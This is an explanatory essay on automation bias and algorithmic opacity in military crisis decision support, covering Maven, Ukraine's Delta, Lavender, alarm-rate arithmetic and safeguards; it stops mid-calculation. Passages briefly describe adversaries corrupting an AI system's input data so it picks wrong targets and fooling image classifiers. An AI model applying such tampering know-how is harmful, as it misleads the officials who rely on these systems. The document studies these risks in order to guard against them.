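# Automation bias and algorithmic opacity in military crisis decisions

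## How algorithmic advice reaches people who decide in a crisis

A military decision support system is software that gives information, warnings or recommendations to a person who then makes the decision. Armed forces have used such aids for decades, from early-warning computers to mathematical models of a whole campaign. Newer versions rely on machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some now include large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Researchers worry that users will trust the output too much and have no way to see how the software produced it, problems that matter most when a false belief could start a war.

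### What a crisis demands

In international politics, a crisis is a confrontation between states with high stakes, little time and a raised chance of war. Crisis management means trying to protect one's interests without starting an unwanted war. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which illustrates fairly well what a government needs in a crisis.

Managing a crisis requires accurate information, time and control of one's own forces. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders had aerial photographs of the Soviet missile sites but did not know that Soviet forces on the island already held tactical nuclear warheads, so an invasion looked less dangerous than it was. President Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing a naval blockade, and in that time he and his advisers moved away from an early air strike. Both sides had difficulty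 controlling their forces. On 27 October, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another without Moscow's approval.

Finally, each side has to send signals that the other can understand. The US Navy dropped small practice charges to make Soviet submarines surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the procedure, but it seems never to have reached the crews. An officer aboard one submarine later recalled that his captain took the explosions for an attack. The episode came close to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts lead to more violence because they affect the other side in ways nobody intended or foresaw.

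Decision support software affects all of these needs, most directly information and time, because it changes what leaders believe and how long they have to check it.

### From the sensor to the leader

Suppose a drone films a column of vehicles leaving a garrison near a disputed border. Software already in service would do much of the work as the footage moved up the chain of command. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, is a good guide to this software. It describes the US military's main platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes.

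The film first enters a platform alongside many other feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its Maven system in 2024. No staff can look at all of that. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. So software filters the material first, and people may never see what it fails to flag.

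The next step is classification. A computer-vision model, a program that recognises objects in pictures, draws a yellow box around each vehicle and labels it. It may label fuel trucks as missile launchers. An analyst must confirm or correct the label, a check that CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. This helps when analysts are busy, but is less clearly an advantage when the label is wrong.

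The confirmed sighting then joins radar tracks and intercepted radio traffic in a situation report, which units routinely send up the chain of command. The US Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing these reports with a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also search thousands of earlier detections for patterns and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. Interpreting intentions involves predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and direct observations are both lacking. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) distinguish these from predictions based on physical laws in *AI for Military Decision-Making*.

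A commander will rarely read every report, so software may summarise them. During the 2026 war with Iran, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, seated programmers beside its operations staff to build small applications on the spot. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed the command's chief data and AI officer. One tool gave the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds, replacing four to five hours of staff work, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which retells the interview. Another selected and summarised State Department cables likely to affect the command's access to bases and airspace. The figures all come from one official, and nobody has independently verified them. The cable tool matters most for crisis management,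 because an embassy cable can carry the first hint that a government wants to back down, and a filter that looks for overflight permissions might well miss it.

Software may also recommend a course of action. Once a Maven user selects a target, the system can propose aircraft or weapons to strike it and rank them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen.

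Above the commander, advice takes a more political route. The Joint Staff uses Maven, and its chairman is the president's principal military adviser. But a president or prime minister usually receives a briefing made up of a few pages and a spoken presentation. By then, a label that the software scored as 70% likely may have become a statement that launchers are moving. To see the original uncertainty, a leader would need the information's provenance, a record of where it came from and what people and programs did to it. Without that record, a leader can depend heavily on a machine while believing that the advice came from a general.

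### Advice and autonomous weapons

A decision support system leaves the choice of action to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. An old example of an autonomous weapon is Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches an area for radar transmitters and dives into one it finds. Maven is a decision support system, since a user has to pick the target and order the attack.

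Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases for suspected combatants. Press accounts in 2024 reported that analysts approved its suggestions within seconds. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths show wrongful use of the system, and the analysts' psychology explains little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of approval within seconds were probably incorrect, and attribute the outcomes to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. The two papers differ on the facts, but in both, whoever set the terms of use made the decision that mattered, well before an analyst saw a name.

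### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong machine advice, which is called a commission error. In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated engine fire with an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% of the pilots did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

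Automation bias can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a pilot on autopilot might let the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the change. Similarly, staff in a command post might miss a mobilisation visible in ordinary satellite pictures because the warning software didn't flag it.

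Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. Experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015 found that people avoided an algorithm after watching it make a mistake, even though it still outperformed them. Kahn and colleagues give a military example, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected the output. The US Navy's inquiry put more emphasis on the crew misreading accurate data under strain, so the case fits the definition only loosely.

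Calibrated trust lies between the two. It is reliance that matches how often the system is right in the task at hand. For example, a classifier might label vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 over open desert but only 60 times in 100 in snow. An officer with calibrated trust would act on it fairly readily in the desert and ask for a second source in snow. The classifier's overall average would mislead the officer in both places. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ much from their training data, and data about war are scarce. Crises are rarer still, so officers get few chances to learn how often a system is right in one.

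Jovchevski and colleagues add a condition to the usual definition of automation bias. There must be contrary evidence that the user could recognise with reasonable effort. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows the bias only if the instruments contradict it. By this standard, a minister who acts on a false summary with no means of checking it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. The fault then lies at an earlier stage in the summary's route to the minister, or in the lack of a record of where its information came from.

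They also distinguish weak automation bias, in which the user never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the user sees it and defers to the machine anyway. For example, two duty officers might receive the same false alert of a missile launch. One reports it to a superior without opening the radar feed. The other opens the feed, sees no missile, and still reports the launch because the alert system has a good record.

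Medical experiments illustrate each form most clearly. For the weak form, Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated electronic system. When the software gave incorrect advice in the simpler scenarios, omission errors rose by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no software support. The researchers attributed this partly to students looking up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

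Rosbach and colleagues studied the strong form of automation bias by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own figure for a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make these changes from correct to wrong more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

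An expert who feels unsure and knows that the software has usually been right may be rational to defer, so there is a fair objection to calling this a bias. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that calibration depends on how well reliance tracks the system's real performance, regardless of the user's confidence. A single bad outcome is weak evidence of poor calibration, since even well-placed trust in an imperfect system will sometimes lead a person wrong. Results over many cases are better evidence, and in Rosbach's experiment deference did harm somewhat more often than good.

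They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players judged whether a partner would cooperate and then received advice. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received encouragement labelled as coming from an AI. The same kind of advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. The difference between the AI and human results is hard to attribute to the content of the advice, although a laboratory game is very different from a decision in a command post.

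The first duty officer might do better with a few more minutes, or with a rule that someone must open the radar feed before reporting. These measures might not help the second, who has already looked at the evidence and could discount another screen of it too.

Algorithmic opacity means that users, commanders or outsiders cannot see how a system produced an output. The cause may be the complexity of the model, official or commercial secrecy, or a user's lack of training.

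### Systems in use in 2026

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In October the Marine Corps extended access from selected commands to the whole service, including reserves. The deputy defence secretary had ordered in March that Maven become a program of record, with a settled place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Harper mentioned the order eight days before that deadline but did not report that it had been carried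 out.

Officials credit Maven with much of the pace of the Iran campaign, in which American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. These figures measure speed and volume. CSIS writes that the system can speed up targeting without losing rigour or judgment, but it gives no error rate to check this claim against.

Maven's language functions ran on Claude, a model from Anthropic, until a dispute over permitted uses led the Pentagon to declare the company a supply-chain risk and require contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and when CSIS wrote, it was unclear which model, if any, would replace Claude. Switching models makes calibrated trust harder to maintain, because officers who have learned where one model tends to fail would have to start again with another, perhaps behind the same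 interface.

Ukraine's Delta began as a digital map on which soldiers and volunteers recorded Russian positions. Unverified entries piled up until commanders struggled to tell which were genuine, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*, and the developers then added surveillance cameras and satellite intelligence. The defence minister authorised Delta for all levels of the forces in August 2025. By November it had more than 200,000 users, according to the Ukrainian news report *Україна залучить ШІ до прогнозування ударів російських дронів* from 24 Канал.

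Delta combines drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and field reports into one picture that commanders can open on a tablet or phone. An AI module called Vezha finds and marks Russian vehicles. Ukraine and NATO have also developed a model that forecasts Russian drone strikes. The defence ministry says the model is ready for use in the forces' situational awareness systems. Journalists assume this means Delta, but the ministry has not confirmed it.

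Delta is also about to spread beyond Ukraine. The Ukrainian and German defence ministers signed a letter of intent in November 2026 to give Germany access (UA.News, *Ukraina zapewni Niemcom dostęp do cyfrowego systemu bojowego DELTA*). *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the German forces will adapt the software to their own needs but will not receive Ukraine's combat data. They may therefore have to find out for themselves how reliable its outputs are outside the war that shaped it.

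There is less evidence about other countries. Probasco and colleagues found in April 2025 that Russia already used algorithms to assess forces and choose courses of action in a highly formulaic way. China's army had asked for proposals for software to model decisions by battalion and company commanders, and a Chinese firm, StarSee, was advertising a system to guide commanders with live intelligence. Tenders and advertisements are better evidence of what armed forces want than of what they use. Some of the proposals in the survey extended beyond the battlefield to estimating the likelihood of a future conflict or of political instability in another country, which is close to what a head of government would ask in a crisis.

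## The case that trusted and opaque advice makes crises more dangerous

Software and generals can both be wrong about how likely war is, but the case against machine advice is that its mistakes are less likely to be caught before a leader acts on them. If people trust the software, few will check its answer. If nobody can see how the software arrived at it, those who do check have little to go on. A mistake that a staff might once have caught can then reach a leader who has minutes to act. The rival government sees only the action, and may respond with force.

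This argument developed between 2018 and 2026. Some writers focused on speed and others on opacity or misplaced trust, but hardly any made the full case, which combines all three.

### Speed, hidden errors and trust

Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and four colleagues wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that automation could speed up combat until people had less control over the conduct of war. Systems authorized to act would react without waiting for human approval, and commanders would use AI to absorb information and send out orders faster.

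They also described two weaknesses in image classifiers and wanted "red teams", testers who play the enemy, to attack such systems before anyone deployed them. An enemy could fool the classifiers, and the classifiers could label objects without accounting for the wider context. For example, a classifier might correctly find missile launchers outside a garrison, but its output would not show that the army holds an exercise there every autumn.

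The CNAS report is mostly about what AI could do for national security and how it might change economies and politics. Miscalculation between states comes up only as a question in the conclusion. The report's remarks on context are also dated, since language models can now summarise a diplomatic cable or suggest what a troop movement means. They may well handle context better than the classifiers of 2018. But that gives staff more reason to consult them about an adversary's intentions, where a wrong answer is hard to spot.

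In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, Zachary Davis of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory suggests that faster decisions might have changed the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis. He notes that on 19 October 1962 General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy he saw no solution in Cuba except direct military action. Kennedy waited, and diplomacy settled the matter before the end of the month.

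Besides haste, he worries that the battlefield systems he describes would take in nothing about ongoing diplomatic efforts to contain a conflict. An ambassador's promising conversation that morning, for instance, would not change Maven's ranking of the aircraft available for a strike. LeMay reached his view without any software, and Kennedy was free to reject it. For the comparison to hold, machine advice would have to leave a leader less time to change his mind.

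Davis also treats opacity as a security problem. An enemy can corrupt the data that feed an AI system so that it picks the wrong targets, and users who cannot see how the system reaches its results would struggle to notice the tampering. Even without tampering, he argues, the error rate may be too high. A system that is right 90% of the time may be good enough for research but still mislead a leader deciding whether to go to war.

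His overall conclusion is less alarming than these passages suggest. He thinks better intelligence can help leaders decide well, and that AI may strengthen deterrence in Europe and Asia by helping the United States and its allies counter Russian and Chinese forces. He concludes that the basic logic of deterrence remains steady. He says little about how much users defer to machines.

*The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, includes Melanie Sisson's summary of a two-day workshop in New York. The diplomats, researchers and people from industry who took part thought that as a system becomes harder to understand, people may trust it because they can no longer inspect it, which makes them even less likely to notice its errors.

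Suppose an alarm sounds whenever radar picks up an object above a set speed. An officer can understand that rule and see when it has misfired, but cannot follow a model that weighs thousands of inputs, and so relies on the model's reputation. If errors then go unnoticed, the reputation will be better than the system deserves, which encourages officers to trust it even more.

The participants also worried about haste. A government that wants to decide quickly, or fears that its rival will, may act on whatever the AI presents. Sisson writes that such pressure makes leaders more prone to automation bias, which she says includes rejecting contradictory or surprising information. Rejecting such information would be especially harmful after a false warning, when the report that contradicts the AI may be the only accurate one.

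Two other concerns from the workshop were about whether anyone would find the fault in time. Linking several AI systems could make a malfunction in command and control harder to locate, and competition between states could push armed forces to deploy tools they had not tested enough. All of this is expert opinion, as Sisson reports no experiments, and her summary also includes a caution against alarmism.

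### From the battlefield to the decision for war

A project at the Australian National University moved the question from combat to whether a state should go to war at all. It ran from 2022 to 2025 with funding from Australia's Department of Defence. Its leader, Toni Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, presents four "complications" that the researchers expect as AI enters such decisions:

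- AI displaces human judgment, which may weaken deterrence and cause unintended escalation.
- Automation bias makes decision makers less likely to use their own expertise, or to keep it up.
- Algorithmic opacity may damage the legitimacy of a decision to use force, both at home and abroad.
- AI changes organisations and chains of command, and may make their decisions better or worse.

The third complication is legitimacy, since a public may refuse to support a war if its government cannot explain what led to it. Other parts of the report link opacity to hidden errors. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis point out that machine learning prevents reviewers from auditing particular steps leading to a decision. Sarah Logan, who studied language models in intelligence work, adds that agencies buying a model from a company cannot easily check its training data for credibility or outside interference.

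Erskine and Jenny Davis also describe how automation bias could become part of a state's procedures. For example, a ministry might allow an hour for checking each forecast of an adversary's moves, then cut the hour to ten minutes after a year of accurate forecasts. An officer who doubts the next forecast would have too little time to test it. Such deference is harder to correct by training alone, because it no longer depends on what any one officer believes. Erskine and Davis fear that a state which works this way would also become worse at learning from its mistakes.

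Erskine thinks leaders may treat the software as if it could bear responsibility for the decision, which would make it easier to start a war. She also expects its predictions to give them unwarranted certainty about whether force is permissible. Whether an attack is imminent, or whether force is the last resort, is a matter of judgment with several defensible answers. If a system returns only one answer, with a percentage attached, leaders may not discuss the others.

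Neil Renic's *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasts of victory. Renic concedes that people have a dismal record of making them. Governments have repeatedly overestimated their chances and underestimated the cost, and in 2022 many experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly. Software might seem an improvement because it isn't subject to anger or to pressure to agree with colleagues.

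Renic doubts it, partly because armies can count tanks and money but not morale, will or luck. American officials in Vietnam relied on statistics that were often wrong or irrelevant, and they misjudged how long the other side would keep fighting. They did so without AI, which suggests that people are tempted to rely too much on numbers in general. Renic's more distinctive claim is that AI may sometimes be as unreliable as people but make errors that are harder to find and correct. If he is right, a machine could be as accurate as a human adviser and still be more dangerous. He gives reasons for this claim but no measurements.

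Governments have offered some reassurance by promising to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) lists several of these promises. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control in November 2024, and 61 states backed similar language after a summit in Seoul that year. American policy is to keep a human "in the loop", meaning an active participant, for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

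These promises rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they do much less to keep a president from relying heavily on a machine's account of events. The American wording does cover the information that reaches the president, but having a human present who trusts the software would meet its terms. Erskine and Miller add that diplomats have concentrated on weapons and mostly overlooked software that informs the decision to go to war.

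### From a wrong label to retaliation

The parts of the argument form a sequence. Suppose again that a drone films vehicles leaving a garrison near a disputed border, and software mislabels fuel trucks as missile launchers.

Wrong outputs of this kind are well documented. Davis cites researchers who got a Google image system to mistake a rifle for a helicopter. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who contributed to Erskine's report, writes that errors could enter a decision to use force through poor training of the system, another state's tampering with the data, or unexpected interactions between two AI systems.

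An analyst now has to confirm the label and does so without looking closely at the film. Researchers have also observed this behaviour among the pilots and medical students already described. Soldiers and officials have taken part in experiments too, though how far the results apply to a real crisis is debatable.

The report then goes to headquarters. If the film comes with it, a second analyst can look for herself. But if the platform has merged the film with radar tracks and intercepted messages into a single assessment that an attack is likely, she may be unable to tell which source produced the conclusion, or that it depends entirely on one bad label. Software of this sort is in use. However, none of these papers documents a crisis in which opacity hid the decisive error from a reviewer, so this part of the case relies on argument.

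The defence minister hears that launchers may be in range and could fire within minutes. The evidence is mixed on whether AI leaves leaders less time to decide. Officials report large time savings in staff work, but faster staff work can give a leader more time to think. Jennifer Spindel, introducing the discussion papers in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Stanley Center and Stimson Center volume, accepts that AI could both lengthen and shorten the time for decisions. Leaders lose time if each side expects the other to use its speed to strike first.

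Davis argues that if AI made it possible to find mobile missiles and submarines, their owner could fear losing them in a surprise attack. It might then prepare to launch on warning, which means firing before any enemy weapon has landed. A false alarm would become more dangerous for both sides, including the one whose software works perfectly. Davis was predicting the effects of technology that did not exist when he wrote.

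The minister orders an air strike on the column. The rival knows the trucks carried fuel, so it sees the strike as unprovoked aggression. Governments and crews have misread each other in this way without AI. One example is the Soviet submarine captain who mistook practice depth charges for an attack.

The attacking state could say that its software made a mistake, but Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a machine's error less readily than a human one. Opacity would make the explanation harder to believe, since a government that cannot reconstruct the error has little evidence to offer. Deeks also thinks such an attack would probably violate international law unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or some other recognised excuse applied.

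Finally, the rival retaliates. Davis thinks misread data could lead to this, but neither he nor the other authors describe a case in which AI advice led two states to war this way. Erskine and Miller say that AI already affects decisions about war indirectly, through intelligence work. They consider a more direct role "imminent and inevitable" but call their own proposal speculative.

A crisis simultaneously weakens several of the checks that should usually stop a sequence this long. The analyst might look at the film, or the minister might telephone the other capital, and either would be enough to stop it. But fear of a first strike shortens the time for review, and hurried reviewers rely more on the machine.

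That reply is plausible, but it depends on time pressure making people defer more to advice, and the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment did not abandon correct judgments more often when hurried. They were not working under the threat of a missile attack, however, so the result weakens the reply but does not refute it.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this and do not describe any real system. Suppose that:

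- the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000;
- the system detects 99% of attacks;
- it gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 peaceful days.

Imagine a million such days. There are 100 attacks, and the system detects 99 of them. On the other 999,900 days it gives about 1,000 false alarms. Of roughly 1,099 alarms in all, 99 are real, which is about 9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same result:

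0.99 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

The system's 99% detection rate is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, but an officer might mistake it for the chance of an attack if there is an alarm. An officer with calibrated trust would take the alarm seriously, because the estimated chance of an attack is about 900 times higher once it sounds, but would still think the alarm was probably false.

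A human reviewer is supposed to catch the system's false alarms. Without review, there is one for every 1,000 peaceful days. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of them lets one through about every 27 years. A reviewer who defers to the machine and catches only 20% lets one through about every three and a half years, which is eight times as often with the same software. People who hold this view care so much about automation bias because a government could buy an excellent system and lose much of the benefit through the habits of the people who use it.

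The comparison assumes that neither reviewer ever dismisses a real attack. In practice, someone who rejects many alarms will sometimes reject a true one, and a reviewer who rejected every alarm would catch all the false ones but miss every real attack.

The figures also change once a crisis begins. If the chance of an attack rose to 1 in 100 per day and nothing else changed, about 91% of alarms would be real, and officers would be right to trust the system more. But the false alarm rate would probably rise too, because troops leave their garrisons, aircraft disperse and radars switch on during a crisis, and much of this activity resembles preparation for an attack. If the system gave a false alarm on 1 in 50 days without an attack, only about a third of its alarms would be real. Officers who had used the system only in peacetime would not know which figure was closer to the truth.

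### Why a second reviewer may add little

A natural response is to have two people check every alarm, which works very well if they use different evidence. Suppose, with the original numbers, that the first reviewer catches 90% of false alarms. The second has a separate radar, unconnected to the warning software, and catches 90% of the rest. Only 0.01 false alarms per 1,000 peaceful days get past both, or about one every 270 years.

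Now suppose that both reviewers look at the same screen. In nine out of ten false alarms, the screen shows a flaw, such as a missile launch from the middle of a lake, and the first reviewer catches it. In the tenth, the screen looks exactly as it would in a real attack. The second reviewer has no further information, and neither would a third or fourth, so the share of false alarms that pass review stays at 0.1.

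A second reviewer can still help if the first carelessly missed something visible. Two deferential reviewers who each independently caught 20% of false alarms would let through 0.64 per 1,000 peaceful days, compared with 0.8 for one reviewer. That is a small gain for doubling the staff, and it would shrink if the second reviewer checked less carefully after hearing that a colleague had approved the alarm.

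The table gives the results for the same million days, again assuming that reviewers never reject a real attack.

| Review of each alarm | Real alarms passed on | False alarms passed on | Chance that an alarm passed on is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One deferential reviewer | 99 | 800 | 11% |
| One careful reviewer | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two careful reviewers, same screen | 99 | 100 | 50% |
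| Two careful reviewers, separate evidence | 99 | 10 | 91% |

A president might not be able to tell the last two rows apart, because in both cases an adviser would say that two officers had examined the alarm and confirmed it. Yet the alarm is very probably real in one case and has no better than an even chance of being real in the other.

Separate evidence is also hard to arrange. Maven combines so many data sources that an officer who checks another report for confirmation may be reading something that already went into the alarm, or that the same software wrote. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's report, wants governments to assess the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence from non-nuclear allies too. If an ally's warning came from the same model or satellite feed, it would look like independent confirmation but add almost no new evidence. To recognize this, a leader would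 need to know which data and models produced both reports before the time to decide ran out.

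## The case that the danger can be managed

People misread crises long before software advised them, as American leaders did over Cuba in 1962. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks recalls that American analysts misjudged what they saw in Kabul in 2021 before a mistaken strike. A fair test of AI advice compares it with the advice a government would otherwise get from people who are tired, short of time and inclined to see what they expect.

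More hopeful writers think better sensing and faster analysis could prevent some of these mistakes. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automating nuclear forces, summarises their argument that AI may make early warning better at telling real attacks from false alarms, because it can process far more data in a short time. Pessimists reply that such systems fail, and that there is little data on nuclear war to train them on.

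### Buying time for leaders

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) worry about automation bias, but they also think well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a crisis. Most of the automation they discuss follows rules that experts wrote by hand. They considered machine learning too immature then to run nuclear operations without human control.

Software could give a president more time to decide by speeding up the steps before and after the decision. As a hypothetical example, suppose a radar detects missiles 25 minutes before they would land. Officers need 10 minutes to check whether the detection is real, and an order to respond needs 5 minutes to reach the forces, which leaves the president 10 minutes. If software halves the time for both tasks, the president has 17.5 minutes.

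Checking the software's assessment can easily use up the time the software saves. If officers spend seven and a half minutes on the check, the president is back to having 10 minutes, though with a better-tested warning. Skipping the check gives the president more time to think, but about a warning that may be wrong.

Automation can also help leaders wait by making their forces quicker to respond. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Both could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about 10 seconds, which Horowitz and colleagues think made leaders comfortable with the change. But a Russian missile launched by accident would reportedly have reverted to its wartime target automatically.

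The Soviet Union may have gone much further with a system called Perimeter. Former Soviet officers described sensors that could detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the system then lost contact with the General Staff, it would give duty officers in a bunker the authority to launch. By these accounts, it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that someone would retaliate after their deaths, so that they could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of firing at once. The accounts disagree on how automatic the system was and whether it ever entered service. Even on the most favorable account, Soviet leaders would have gained time to decide by giving up control over a later launch.

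Horowitz and colleagues find the most promising gains in early warning, where software could help people recognise false cues, and in communications, where it could keep orders moving despite jamming. They call many of these gains speculative. They expect most nuclear states to be cautious about automating warning or command further, unless it would reduce false alarms or the state fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack. A government with that fear may accept more errors in return for speed. Chinese officials, for example, seemed to worry more about missed attacks than about false alarms.

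Better intelligence might also prevent a crisis from starting. Horowitz and Scharre suggest in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that AI could make each side's military strength easier to judge, so fewer governments would miscalculate their chances. They admit that AI could also make strength harder to judge, because software is harder to count than tanks.

The time savings officials have reported so far come from staff work. The most striking example, the 15-second summary at US Transportation Command, concerns a daily briefing. Nobody knows how much more time to think such savings would give a president.

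### Whether over-trust responds to training and design

More time helps little if staff accept whatever the software produces. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that this problem is tractable because automation bias depends on what users know, how engineers design the system and what an organisation expects of its staff, all of which people can change.

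Horowitz and colleagues' main military example is the US Army's Patriot air defence system. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The crews had the final say on firing, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", and that Patriot operators now train on these incidents and similar scenarios. They give no figures for how crews performed before and after the change.

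Kahn and colleagues contrast the Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis combat system. The Army's procedures favoured the machine, while the Navy's favoured the human operator. This supports the hopeful view because it suggests that over-trust comes partly from choices an organisation makes and could reverse. But bias against the automation also caused harm in the Aegis case, so officers taught to doubt the machine may doubt it even when it is right.

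Civilian experience supports a more cautious view. In the first fatal American accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend Autopilot for drivers who kept misusing it. Four months later, regulators opened a new investigation that also covered the update. When Kahn and colleagues wrote, nobody yet knew whether the update had worked.

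Tesla supplied no training or test with the update, and drivers could ignore the written instructions. An army has more control because it can bar officers from using a system until they pass an exam. Kahn and colleagues recommend such qualification standards. They also want manufacturers to keep controls and alerts consistent across upgrades, because an interface that behaves in an unfamiliar way can mislead even highly trained airline pilots.

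### Safeguards for the people who check the machine

Suppose again that software labels fuel trucks near a border as missile launchers. One safeguard would be to have the analyst record her own judgment before she sees the label. If she writes "trucks, type unclear" and the software then labels them launchers, her superior can see the difference and ask about it. This would fix the step where an analyst confirms a label without looking closely.

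In Rosbach's experiment, pathologists made their own estimates first but still abandoned 38 correct judgments after seeing the AI's answer. The experiment was not designed to test the effect of estimating first, so its results cannot show how many more correct judgments they would have abandoned without doing so. Writing down an opinion makes people look at the evidence, which addresses weak automation bias but may do less for the strong form.

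Judging first also takes time. An analyst could hardly do it for every vehicle in 179 streams of data, so a headquarters would have to reserve it for outputs that might lead to the use of force.

Another safeguard is to show, beside each output, the system's tested error rates under the conditions in which officers are using it. This is meant to keep "70% likely" from turning into "launchers are moving". Kahn and colleagues found that harm often follows when users think a system is more capable than it is, which suggests that accurate figures would help. But people ignore written warnings, as Tesla's drivers did, so an officer would probably have to use the figure in the assessment itself.

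For warning systems, good figures are hard to get. Suppose the true rate of false alarms is 1 in 1,000 peaceful days. The chance of seeing none in 3,000 days is

(1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

A system would therefore have to run for about eight years without a false alarm before its owners could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was lower than 1 in 1,000. Testers can replay old recordings to add more days of data, but a software update may make the earlier results unreliable. Detection rates are even harder to estimate. Horowitz and colleagues point out that no pre-emptive nuclear attack has ever happened, so there is no data on what reliably signals that one is imminent. An accurate label might have to give a false alarm rate for peacetime and leave the detection rate blank.

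Officers can also practise spotting wrong output in exercises where trainers feed the software corrupted film or a scene unlike its training data. Ordinary use makes people less watchful, and the better a system works from day to day, the less they learn about how it fails. After testing Autopilot in 2016, Tesla's then president wrote that he had missed motorway exits because he was busy with emails and calls.

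The retraining of Patriot crews shows that an army can adopt this safeguard, but it doesn't show how well the safeguard works. Trainers would also have to choose carefully how many failures to include. If half the alarms in an exercise are false, officers may expect the same error rate from a real system that is nearly always right. A few dramatic failures could also cause algorithm aversion.

Explanations of how the software reached an answer are a further option, but researchers disagree about whether they help.

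### Safeguards for what reaches the leader

A label on AI-derived text would show a minister which sentences a model wrote and which data the model used. Without the label, the minister might take the text for a general's opinion. Labels would help most when two reports seem to confirm each other but come from the same model and satellite feed.

A label that says only "AI" might make matters worse. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, the AI label seemed to make advice more persuasive. A government might be more suspicious of software than those players were. Still, the result suggests that a label should include the sources and the tested error rate, so that readers have something to check.

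A stricter rule would require confirmation from an independent source before anyone uses force, because two reviewers who look at the same screen can be misled by the same error. In the hypothetical warning system example, a separate radar reduced the number of false alarms that got through by 90 percent.

The earlier example assumed that reviewers never reject a real attack. Suppose instead that the separate radar confirms only 90% of the attacks that the first system detects:

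0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89

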